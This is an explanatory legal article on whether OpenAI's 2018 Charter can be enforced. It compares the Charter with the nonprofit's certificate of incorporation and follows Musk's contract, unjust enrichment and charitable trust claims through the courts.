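# Whether the OpenAI Charter is legally enforceable

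## The Charter, the certificate of incorporation and the companies they govern

The OpenAI Charter is a short statement of principles that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published on its website in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit research laboratory. The Charter explains how OpenAI would pursue its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also contains promises that companies rarely make, including one to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first.

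OpenAI has since grown into a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and people who think it has drifted from its early promises have looked for ways to hold it to them. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued, and former employees tried to support his case with a brief. Law professors, economists and nonprofits wrote to two state attorneys general. They all faced the same problem, which is that a statement of principles on a website does not normally bind anyone unless something else gives it legal force, such as a contract, a trust, a company's governing documents or a public official with power to act.

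### The text of April 2018

In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison traced the Charter's wording through the Internet Archive and found no change since at least a capture of 11 March 2019.

OpenAI begins the Charter by describing it as a strategy refined over two years, with feedback from people inside and outside the organisation. It then states the mission and adds that it will try to build AGI itself, but will "also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to reach the same outcome. It introduces the four headings that follow with the phrase "we commit to the following principles". Read strictly, that phrase makes everything under the headings a commitment, but the sentences there are a mix of commitments and other kinds of statement.

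| Heading | Reads as a commitment | Reads as an aim, a belief or a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly distributed benefits | To use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all; to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power"; to "always diligently act" to minimize conflicts of interest | OpenAI anticipates needing substantial resources |
| Long-term safety | To do the research that makes AGI safe and promote its adoption; to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that nears AGI first | OpenAI worries about a late race without time for precautions |
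| Technical leadership | None | OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities"; it will "strive to lead" in areas close to its mission |
| Cooperative orientation | To "actively cooperate" with research and policy institutions; to provide public goods | OpenAI "seek[s] to create a global community"; it expects to publish less of its research over time |

A promise can be firmly worded and still be hard to enforce. OpenAI commits to using its influence "for the benefit of all", but a judge would have trouble saying which product launch or licensing deal broke that commitment. The promise to stop competing is more specific because it names an event and an action, though OpenAI left the details to later agreements.

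OpenAI's lawyers have found the Charter's "Technical Leadership" section the most useful, though it contains no promise. When OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims against Musk in April 2025, it summarised the Charter by quoting the mission and the sentence saying that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities. It quoted the same two passages a month later in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. Critics quote other lines, above all "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

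That sentence sounds like law because a fiduciary duty is an enforceable duty to put someone else's interests first, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), by Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University, opens by setting it beside similar promises to benefit humanity from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's promise is on an "About" page, OpenAI's is in the Charter, and Anthropic's is in its certificate of incorporation, the only one of the three documents that legally creates a company.

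### The certificate of incorporation

A corporation comes into existence when someone files a certificate of incorporation with a state. Jonathan Levy signed the nonprofit's certificate and filed it in Delaware on 8 December 2015. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed to join California's registry of charities, includes the certificate's full text.

Under the purpose clause in Article Third, the corporation's specific purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology would benefit the public, and the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The clause also ruled out organising the corporation for anyone's private gain. It did not mention AGI or safety. Article Fifth "irrevocably dedicated" the corporation's property to these purposes.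 If the nonprofit closed, any assets left after paying its debts had to go to another tax-exempt body or to a government for a public purpose.

The nonprofit amended the certificate in April 2020. OpenAI (2025) quoted both versions in a motion for summary judgment, which asked the judge to decide Musk's claims without a trial. The purpose changed from funding a kind of technology to ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", wording that OpenAI had used in the Charter two years earlier. The amended certificate drops the reference to open source and says the corporation will "seek to distribute" the resulting technology for the public benefit "when applicable". The original also contained the hedges "seek" and "when applicable".

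Since 2020, the certificate has included one sentence of the Charter, but not the promises about conflicts of interest, safety research and rival projects. One consequence, according to Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability quoted in Fortune (2026), is that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety, because neither the nonprofit's mission nor the business's mentions it explicitly. The Charter has a section on safety, but anyone who wants to enforce it through the purpose clause has to argue that AGI cannot benefit all of humanity unless it is safe. That argument is reasonable, but it leaves a board more discretion than an express duty would.

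The certificate matters more in court than the Charter because people who run a charity owe duties to its stated purpose. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, relies on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision. The court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The letter also notes that courts in both states read certificates much as they read contracts. Delaware judges keep to the plain meaning unless the words are ambiguous, while California judges admit outside evidence more readily. The Charter could therefore serve as evidence of what OpenAI meant by the mission, even if it binds nobody.

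The Charter contains no amendment procedure, but the certificate had one. Under the bylaws in the 2017 filing, members had a vote on any amendment to the certificate, and the nonprofit's directors were its only members. The directors could therefore rewrite the nonprofit's purpose, but they had to vote on the change and file it with Delaware.

### Two documents with one name

Lawyers often call a certificate of incorporation a "corporate charter" or simply a "charter". Press reports and court papers about OpenAI often do the same, so a statement that something "violates OpenAI's charter" may refer to a certificate of incorporation, not the Charter of April 2018.

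The Charter can also be mistaken for the certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's lawyers cited "the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" in their counterclaims, directly after a paragraph about the certificate, and "the Nonprofit's Charter" in the letter to California. Both labels look like references to the Delaware filing, but the letter's footnote leads to the Charter's web page. *Not for Private Gain* avoids the problem by calling the certificate the "Articles of Incorporation".

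A quotation's source is usually clear from its content. Language about open source or private gain comes from the certificate, while language about a fiduciary duty to humanity or assisting a rival comes from the Charter. The mission has been in both documents since 2020, so it doesn't identify the source.

Two further texts add to the confusion. The nonprofit describes its mission in its annual tax filings, and Fortune found that the wording has changed over the years. In 2016 and 2017 the stated goal was to advance digital intelligence "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), whose five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not mention the Charter or promise to stop competing with anyone. In June, OpenAI's public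 policy agenda described these five principles as the guide to the company's work (OpenAI, 2026).

### The companies

When OpenAI wrote "we commit" in the Charter in April 2018, "we" meant the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. The companies that later ran its business did not yet exist. Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had founded the nonprofit on 8 December 2015, a date given both by OpenAI and by its opponent in the later litigation, Musk (2024), in *Complaint*. The nonprofit relied on donations, which OpenAI puts at about $133 million between 2016 and 2020.

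Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so it formed a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI, L.P., in September 2018. Most accounts date the company to 2019 because OpenAI announced it in March of that year. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. The structure later grew to include several limited liability companies. Their investors agreed to terms that put the mission ahead of profit. The terms that one of these companies, Aestas (2023), adopted in April 2023 also put the principles of the "OpenAI Inc. Charter" ahead of profit.

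On 28 October 2025 the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and of others affected by the company's conduct. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more if the share price rises enough. The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can replace them at any time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

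A promise by one legal person does not automatically bind another, even a subsidiary, so the Charter did not automatically bind each new company. If it applied to the for-profit, it did so through another document. Before October 2025 that would have been the operating agreement. Since then it would be the memorandum of understanding (California Attorney General, 2025), in which the PBC agreed to publish the Charter as its principles.

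### What makes a document binding

A document is legally binding when someone can get a court to order compliance or award compensation for a breach. The claimant must have standing, which is the right to bring that particular claim. The duty must be clear enough for a judge to tell whether the defendant broke it. The court must also be able to grant a remedy, such as money, an order to do or stop doing something, or the removal of a director.

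An apartment lease meets all three conditions. The Charter has difficulty meeting them because OpenAI addressed its promises to humanity, which cannot bring a lawsuit. The Charter is also unsigned and has no clause on who may complain of a breach or what the consequences would be. Anyone who wants to enforce it has to use another area of law to supply what is missing, and people have tried or proposed four.

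Contract law protects someone who made an agreement with OpenAI. Musk says he made one, which he calls the founding agreement, a promise to keep OpenAI nonprofit and open source. If that agreement existed, it dates from OpenAI's founding, before the Charter.

Under the law of charitable trusts, a court can enforce the purpose for which someone gave property to charity. The difficult question is who may ask the court to enforce it, and in particular whether a donor may.

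The operating agreement was a contract only among the people and companies with a stake in the for-profit. Of the documents with clear legal force, it came closest to adopting the Charter outright.

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general has that role because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and California's because it holds charitable assets in California. Neither office needs to show that OpenAI promised it anything.

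### Dates, 2015 to 2026

- 8 December 2015: Levy filed the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation in Delaware.
- February 2018: Musk left the board.
- April 2018: OpenAI published the Charter.
- March 2019: OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, according to a chronology that OpenAI later published in answer to Musk.
- 23 April 2020: The nonprofit amended its certificate and adopted the present purpose clause.
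- November 2023: The nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him.
- 29 February 2024: Musk sued in a California state court. He withdrew that suit in June and filed a new one in federal court in August.
- December 2024: OpenAI announced a plan under which a PBC, and no longer the nonprofit, would control the business.
- April 2025: Former employees asked the federal court to accept their brief in Musk's case, and the *Not for Private Gain* letter appeared.
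- 5 May 2025: OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.
- 27 and 28 October 2025: OpenAI signed the California memorandum, Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization. Rob Bonta described the outcome as a set of negotiated concessions in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).
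- 26 April 2026: Altman published the five new principles.
- May 2026: A jury rejected Musk's claims, as Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported.
- 9 September 2026: The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades OpenAI's conduct since the state agreements, counts Christiano as the second director to sit on that board alone.
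- September 2026: Not for Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm, in the PBC's first annual report on the mission, that it still stands by the promise to stop competing.
- 4 December 2026: EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put a value on the nonprofit's interests in the PBC as of the end of 2025.

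## Contract: Musk's claim of a founding agreement

A contract is a promise, or an exchange of promises, that a court will enforce. To prove that one exists, a claimant usually has to show that one side made an offer and the other accepted it. The terms must be definite enough for a judge to tell what each side had to do. Each side must also have given or promised something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The parties don't have to sign anything, but anyone relying on an unwritten contract has to prove its terms with evidence such as emails, witnesses or the parties' behaviour.

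Musk's case against OpenAI began with an alleged contract of this kind. He said that he, Altman and Brockman had agreed in 2015 on what OpenAI would be, that he had contributed money and work in return, and that OpenAI had broken the agreement. The Charter played only a small part in the claim because OpenAI wrote it more than two years later. Still, no other plaintiff has come as close to asking a court to treat OpenAI's early promises as a contract, and most of the weaknesses in Musk's claim are worse in a claim based on the Charter.

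### The agreement Musk described

In the complaint he filed in San Francisco on 29 February 2024, Musk alleged that the founding agreement had two terms. The new lab would be a nonprofit that developed AGI for the benefit of humanity, not for shareholders. It would also be open source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations", and would not keep its technology secret for commercial reasons. In return he gave money, by his account more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020, advised on research and helped with recruiting. He said a call from him persuaded Sutskever to join as chief scientist.

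Musk could not point to a single document containing these terms. He said the founders had recorded the agreement, "among other places", in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and in years of correspondence. In his breach of contract claim, he quoted the certificate's purpose clause and a June 2015 email exchange. In that exchange, Altman proposed an AI lab whose technology would belong to a foundation and serve "the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

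That reply looks like an acceptance, but it is hard to say what Musk accepted. The lines he quoted from Altman's proposal do not mention open source. OpenAI's counterclaims of April 2025 cite another exchange from the same month as the proposal, in which Musk agreed with Altman to keep up an "ongoing conversation" about which work to release openly, so they had not yet settled the point. In January 2016 Sutskever suggested that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share science", and Musk agreed. The certificate says only that the nonprofit will "seek" to open source its technology "when applicable". Musk's version of the term, with safety as the only exception, was stricter than any of the texts he cited for it.

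He had better support for the nonprofit term, since the certificate rules out private gain. But Levy alone signed that document, and it contains no promise to Musk. Within a week, OpenAI's lawyers filed *Defendants’ Application for Complex Designation* (2024), which asked for a specialist court to manage the case more closely. In it, they denied that there was a founding agreement "or any agreement at all with Musk". They also wrote that Musk had never alleged that his early donations were conditional on a specific business plan. That was an overstatement, because he had alleged in the complaint that he gave "on the condition that OpenAI would remain a non-profit".

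The founders came closest to a bargain in 2017, when they argued over whether to create a for-profit company. Musk told the others to either leave or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they had made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk says that Brockman and Sutskever also said they would keep that structure.

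A lawyer could describe this as an offer of money in return for a promise. But Musk's demand for a firm commitment suggests that he did not think he already had one, and Altman's reply stopped short of one. In a motion of October 2025, OpenAI dismissed the founders' messages as, at best, "expressions of present feeling". Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the later federal case, considered the messages when she decided whether Musk could sue for fraud. She called it a "toss-up" whether he had identified "legally binding promises", and let the fraud claim proceed.

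### What happened to the claim

Musk's state complaint made five claims: breach of contract, promissory estoppel (which protects people who rely on a promise), breach of fiduciary duty, unfair competition, and an accounting of how OpenAI had used his money. He asked the court to order OpenAI to publish its research and to rule that GPT-4, then its newest model, was already AGI.

Early comment on the case depended on whether the founding agreement existed. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*, Larry Hamermesh, a retired law professor and expert on Delaware companies, said that Musk could sue because he was a party to the agreement. A party to a contract does have standing without having to show a special interest in the charity, but Hamermesh assumed that the agreement existed. Luís Calderón Gómez, a law professor at Yeshiva University, was more careful.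 In Hetzner (2024), *Elon Musk’s chances against OpenAI look grim*, he said of Musk and the agreement, "If he had that, he'd have a very strong case."

OpenAI responded to the state suit with a demurrer, a request to throw out a complaint because its allegations would not justify a remedy even if they were true. The court was due to hear it on 12 June 2024, but Musk withdrew the suit the day before, and his lawyers gave no reason. The state court therefore never ruled on the founding agreement.

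On 5 August Musk sued again in federal court, with fifteen claims. Fraud and racketeering came first and breach of contract was sixth. He now said that he had made the agreement with Altman in written exchanges in 2015 and that the nonprofit had later adopted it, and he no longer described Brockman as a party. In this version, the technology would be "largely open source". Hetzner reported that OpenAI's lawyers called this the "carcass" of the founding agreement, "lowercased and shunted to the back of the complaint".

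Musk added two claims in case the court found no express contract. One was for breach of an implied-in-fact contract, which people make through their conduct. For example, someone who gets a haircut owes the price even if neither they nor the barber mentioned payment. The other claim was for unjust enrichment, which does not depend on any agreement.

Musk amended the complaint in November 2024 and May 2025, and the case grew to 26 causes of action. In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI listed thirteen that the judge had dismissed, including breach of express contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract. She made these rulings before anyone had weighed evidence, which means that Musk's allegations themselves were not enough to support those claims.

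She did allow the implied contract claim, which alleged that the founders' conduct had created a contract, to go forward, along with unjust enrichment, two kinds of fraud and breach of charitable trust. After the parties had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath, Musk notified the court on 9 October 2025 that he would pursue unjust enrichment and drop implied contract. Eight days later, OpenAI wrote in a motion that he had abandoned his "allegations that a contract existed between the parties". It also said that he had been evasive when its lawyers asked him under oath for facts to support the contract, though the public version of the motion omits his answers.

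At trial on 30 April 2026, Musk acknowledged under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt that he had no contract with OpenAI about the terms of his donations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had relied on his understanding of the mission and on the "corporate charter". "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. "What more do you need to know?" By "corporate charter" he must have meant the certificate of incorporation, since the OpenAI Charter did not exist when he began giving.

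Many donors would say the same, but that describes trust in a type of organisation, not a bargain. Musk had given up the last of his contract claims six months before the admission, but it would make one very hard to revive.

### The Charter as a contract

Musk never sued on the Charter itself. In the factual section of his state complaint, he wrote that Altman had sent him a draft in April 2018 and asked for comments, and he quoted its lines about the benefit of all, the fiduciary duty to humanity and conflicts of interest. He did not quote the Charter in his breach of contract claim, which alleged that OpenAI had licensed GPT-4 to Microsoft, kept the model's design secret and given Microsoft a seat on the board. In the federal complaint, he listed the Charter, "circulated to Musk", among documents in which he said Altman or OpenAI had reaffirmed that the nonprofit would be "open and not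 for-profit".

The Charter is poor evidence for the founding agreement Musk claims. In it, OpenAI does not promise to remain a nonprofit or to open source its technology. OpenAI says it expects safety and security concerns to reduce how much of its research it publishes. That fits the safety exception in the agreement Musk describes, but it is a forecast about publishing, not a promise of open source. Musk also overstated the Charter's line about fiduciary duty. He wrote in the state complaint that under OpenAI's charter the board's "sole fiduciary duty is to humanity", but the Charter's word is "primary", which leaves room for other duties.

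A claimant who relied on the Charter alone would first have to show that something was given in exchange for it, which would be difficult for Musk. He resigned from the board on 21 February 2018, about two months before OpenAI published the Charter. By his own figures, he gave more than $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017, together more than three quarters of his total contributions. Courts do not normally treat a past gift as something given in exchange for a later promise.

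He also reported giving about $3.5 million in 2018 and almost the same in 2019, but said he was relying on the founding agreement when he did so. OpenAI describes the payments that continued until September 2020 as monthly contributions towards rent, and says it did not ask Musk for money after he left the board. Musk had leased OpenAI its first office and paid the rent from the early days, so it is difficult to argue that he made those payments in exchange for the Charter, which was written later.

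The Charter's lack of a named counterparty is also a problem, though it would not defeat every claim, because a company can make a binding offer to the public. In 1892 the English Court of Appeal held the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company to an advertisement that offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. Louisa Carlill had done so and fallen ill, and the company had to pay her. Unlike that advertisement, the Charter does not ask its readers to do anything, so it is unclear how any of them could accept it as an offer.

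Musk was in a better position than an ordinary reader to claim an agreement because Altman sent him the draft personally. But Altman was asking for comments, not offering terms, and the text was still changing. The draft said OpenAI would "always assiduously act" to minimise conflicts of interest, and the published Charter replaced "assiduously" with "diligently".

Most of the Charter's terms, such as the commitment to use OpenAI's influence "for the benefit of all", are also too broad for a contract. In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI cited decisions in which courts refused to act on vague assurances. In one of them, *Clay v. Koch* (1996), the court found a statement that the defendant was "committed" to a company too vague to support a fraud claim. The Charter introduces its principles with "we commit", so OpenAI's lawyers could use the same argument against enforcing the Charter. The argument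 would be weaker against the stop-and-assist clause, the promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it, because that clause names a specific step.

Even a definite promise may be awkward to enforce. OpenAI objected in 2024 that the orders Musk wanted would require "ongoing supervision" by the court, and that one of them would have a judge decide whether a model was AGI. A court that enforced the Charter's promises about AGI would face the same question.

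The best reply is that contract law does not always require a formal exchange. Musk's implied contract claim survived the motion to dismiss, so the judge accepted that a founder's dealings with OpenAI could, if proved, have produced a contract. Someone else might make a similar claim based on the Charter. Suppose OpenAI had shown the Charter to a donor in late 2018, discussed it as a condition of the gift and then taken the money. A court might find that both sides understood the Charter's promises to be part of the deal. But the contract would come from those dealings, with the Charter as evidence of its terms. People who had only read the Charter online would have no such dealings to rely on.

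Promissory estoppel suits a public statement better because it does not require a bargain. The claimant must show a clear promise, reliance that the speaker should have expected, and a loss that it would be unjust to leave uncorrected. Musk pleaded it in the state suit but left it out of the federal complaint of August 2024, so neither court ruled on it. He would have struggled to apply it to the Charter because he gave most of his money before the Charter was published. Someone who turned down a better-paid job to join OpenAI in 2019 because of a specific promise in the Charter would have a more plausible case.

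That person would still have to show that it was reasonable to rely on a general statement of strategy, much of which consists of aims and forecasts. A court that accepted the claim might award only the lost pay. Musk asked for his contributions back if the court would not order OpenAI to perform. Promissory estoppel could therefore compensate a few people for their losses without making OpenAI follow the Charter.

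Musk claimed that the public was the intended beneficiary of the founding agreement. The law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a contract that two parties made for the outsider's benefit, but nobody has identified a contract in which OpenAI promised another party that it would follow the Charter for humanity's benefit. If one existed, a court would also have to decide whether a group as large as humanity could sue under it.

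### Unjust enrichment

After Musk gave up his contract claim, he was left with a claim that assumes there was no contract. If a bank pays money into the wrong person's account, for example, the recipient has to return it, despite never having agreed to, because keeping it would be unfair. Lawyers call this a quasi-contract because the court orders repayment much as if there had been a contract. The claimant has to show that the defendant received a benefit and unjustly kept it at the claimant's expense.

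Musk accordingly pleaded the claim "in the absence of an enforceable agreement". He said he had given money and other help on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, share its technology openly and avoid concentrating power in a few hands. He alleged that OpenAI had accepted the help with no intention of honouring the condition once AGI was within reach. He asked the court to treat the defendants as holding for him all the profits and assets traceable to his contributions, which could have been worth far more than the $44.8 million he says he gave.

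He no longer had to prove offer, acceptance or definite terms, but he still had to show why it was unjust for OpenAI to keep the money. OpenAI argued that California law ordinarily requires a mistake, fraud, coercion or a request. If the claim relied on a request, both sides must have expected Musk to be paid, and a donor does not expect payment. OpenAI pointed to *Coleman v. Frontier Mission Fellowship*, a 2023 California appeal decision. Coleman had donated services to a university on the condition, he said, that it would keep its campus permanently. The court ruled that wanting a recipient to respect a condition is different from expecting payment. The decision is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent, but its facts are close to Musk's.

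If the claim relied on fraud, Musk had to prove that OpenAI's founders made false statements and that he believed them. This again depended on the 2017 messages and on whether "enthusiastic" amounted to a promise. OpenAI also argued that he could not seek restitution while suing for fraud over the same conduct, and that he had sued too late.

Musk could have won on unjust enrichment without the court enforcing any part of the Charter. The remedy would have given him money or assets and left OpenAI's duties to everyone else unchanged.

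Donors also have difficulty getting their money back. "Once the money is handed over, that's it," Brian Quinn, a professor of corporate law at Boston College, told Hetzner in October 2024. Quinn expected the court to throw out Musk's case at the first opportunity, but it did not. The case lasted as long as it did partly because Musk had added a claim for breach of charitable trust, which depends on whether OpenAI used the gifts for their charitable purpose and requires no contract between OpenAI and the donor.

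## Charitable trust: whether a donor can enforce OpenAI's purposes

In a trust, someone holds property and must use it for the benefit of others. A charitable trust serves a public purpose, such as research or the relief of poverty, and a court can order whoever holds the property to keep to that purpose. Musk claimed that his gifts to the nonprofit had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI had broken it by moving the charity's technology and staff into a business.

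When the case reached trial in April 2026, this claim and unjust enrichment were the only two he had left, Fortune (2026) reported.

### What a charitable trust requires

In California, a charitable trust needs property, a charitable purpose, and a settlor (the person whose gift creates the trust) who shows an intention to create one.

Money can be held in trust, but Musk also counted his time, his advice and the use of his name and contacts among his contributions. OpenAI answered that nobody can hold skill or labour in trust. Musk also gave OpenAI some Tesla cars and named four employees who should have them. Those employees received the cars as bonuses, so OpenAI had done what he asked.

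Research that benefits the public is a charitable purpose. The dispute was over whether Musk's gifts had a specific purpose of their own. Both sides relied on the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, the American Law Institute's summary of American trust law, which courts often follow but do not have to. Under section 28, someone who gives a hospital money for its general purposes makes a charitable gift without creating a trust, but someone who gives it money to support medical research does create one.

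The hospital may not spend either gift on a yacht for its chief executive. For the general gift, that limit comes from the hospital's own purposes. It covers everything the hospital owns, and the state attorney general enforces it. The donor of the research gift created an extra duty that applies only to that money, and so has a better claim to enforce it.

OpenAI said Musk's money had gone to the charity for general use. Musk said he had given it on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and be open source.

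### The refused injunction and the motion to dismiss

In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring until the trial. He had to show that he was likely to win, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, that the balance of hardships favoured him, and that the order would serve the public interest. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied the request on 4 March 2025 (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

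The judge reviewed the emails Musk offered as evidence of his intention. Some were the 2015 and 2017 exchanges he had used for his contract claim, and others were less specific. In March 2016 he answered Brockman's account of OpenAI's altruistic aims with "Sounds good". A month later he wrote that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". Apart from the emails, she found no gift document with terms and conditions. She thought the emails "highly suggestive", but there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She called his chance of proving a trust "a toss-up".

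She then found that if a trust did exist, enforcing it would be in the public interest. The balance of hardships "would certainly tip" towards Musk, because Altman and Brockman had disclaimed any intention of using OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also accepted that using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion into a business does irreparable harm. But she noted that Musk had undermined his argument on harm in February 2025, when he and a group of buyers offered about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets.

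These remarks were encouraging for Musk, but they all depended on a trust he had not yet proved. Fortune (2025) concluded that the entire case would depend on whether one existed. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), Joseph Grundfest of Stanford read the judge as saying that "there might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence. The judge offered an early trial on the claim.

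In a footnote, she addressed Musk's right to sue over the trust. He had left the board in 2018, so he needed an interest in OpenAI's assets to sue. She accepted for the time being that his gifts gave him one as a settlor, "given the modern trend in that direction". In the same order, she refused to let him and Shivon Zilis, a former board member, bring a self-dealing claim on the nonprofit's behalf, because neither was still a member, director or officer.

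On 1 May 2025, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) used a single sentence, referring back to the footnote, to let the trust claim proceed. She also ruled that the emails did not make an express contract. The two rulings are compatible because an express contract needs terms that both sides have agreed to in words, while a trust depends on the intent the donor showed when he handed over the property.

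She also let Musk argue that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman owed him a fiduciary duty because of his gifts. That duty would exist if there was a trust or a contract. She did not mention the Charter's sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity.

### Whether a donor can sue

After both sides had gathered evidence, OpenAI asked the judge to reject the trust claim without a trial, arguing that Musk had no right to enforce a trust and that his gifts had no specific purpose. She refused on 15 January 2026 in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The trust Musk alleged arose from his gifts to OpenAI, which is a corporation, although Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* described the claim as one that OpenAI had broken its promise "to operate as a charitable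 trust".

Traditionally, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. Donors no longer own what they have given away, and if they could all sue, a charity could spend its money on lawyers. Gonzalez Rogers traced how California had relaxed the rule, starting with *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), where some of a college's trustees sued to stop their colleagues from turning it into a conventional medical school. The California Supreme Court let them sue because they had a "special interest" in the trust, and it saw "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power". Justice Roger Traynor added in passing that donors who direct their gifts to particular purposes have an interest too.

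OpenAI relied on the same decision, quoting a passage under which only a trustee, a beneficiary, or someone with a reversionary interest (a right to get the property back) can object to the use of trust property. Musk had told the court that he had no reversionary interest.

The two sides also disagreed about *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). A donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA to support basic science research, and later sued, claiming that UCLA had not appointed anyone qualified. UCLA argued that only the attorney general could bring the case, but the California Court of Appeal disagreed. OpenAI said the donor had won that point because the gift agreement contained a reversion, meaning a right to have the gift returned. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that if UCLA broke the terms, the money would have gone to another University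 of California medical school, not back to the donor, so in her view the decision did not depend on a right of return.

She then turned to section 94 of the Third Restatement, published in 2012, which lets the settlor sue to enforce a charitable trust. The equivalent section of the Second Restatement, from 1959, had expressly excluded the settlor. She reasoned that *Holt* had made the Second Restatement part of California law, that California courts now use the Third as its updated version, and that settlors in California can therefore sue. She also held that Musk had a special interest, because he had kept the right to advise on the gifts and there was some evidence that he had attached conditions to them.

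OpenAI had a reasonable objection to this. The Restatement that *Holt* relied on did not let settlors sue to enforce a charitable trust, and the American Law Institute itself acknowledged that allowing them to sue departed from traditional doctrine. OpenAI argued that no California court had endorsed that change, and that a federal judge applying state law must follow it as it stands. Gonzalez Rogers relied on *Autonomous Region of Narcotics Anonymous*, a 2022 appeal decision, to link the two Restatements, but OpenAI said that case was about possible beneficiaries of a trust, not donors.

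OpenAI also cited *Patton v. Sherwood*, a 2007 California appellate decision, for the rule that a settlor who keeps no reversionary interest cannot sue. Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss it. She may have thought it out of date because it predates the Third Restatement, but a California court could still follow it. Her view of donor standing is a trial judge's reading of state law and does not bind other courts.

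Musk also relied on section 5142 of the California Corporations Code, which lets certain people sue over a breach of charitable trust, including those with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets. OpenAI said the section covers only nonprofits incorporated in California and that no court had applied it to one from another state. Gonzalez Rogers replied that OpenAI had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets in California and had allegedly broken its duties there. She found that Musk qualified through his special interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest". That wording was more cautious than her ruling on settlors, and Musk had by then given up his contract claims.

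### Gifts that passed through other charities

OpenAI argued in its defence that Musk had not given it any money. The judge put his donations at about $38 million, though in March 2025 she had called a total of at least $44 million undisputed. He gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 into 2017, and $12.7 million for office space between September 2016 and September 2020. All the money reached OpenAI through other organisations.

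The first gifts went to YC.org, a nonprofit that acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor accepts tax-deductible donations for a project that does not yet have its own tax exemption. Later gifts went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction immediately and later recommends charities to receive grants. The fund's sponsor owns the money and has no legal duty to follow the recommendation.

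OpenAI argued that Musk lost any legal interest in what happened to his donations when he gave up ownership of them in return for the tax deduction. It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in 2022 against Philip Pinkert, a donor who had complained that the sponsor of his fund charged excessive fees. OpenAI argued that Musk's position was even weaker, because he was suing a charity that his funds had chosen to support. It said no court had ever let a donor do that.

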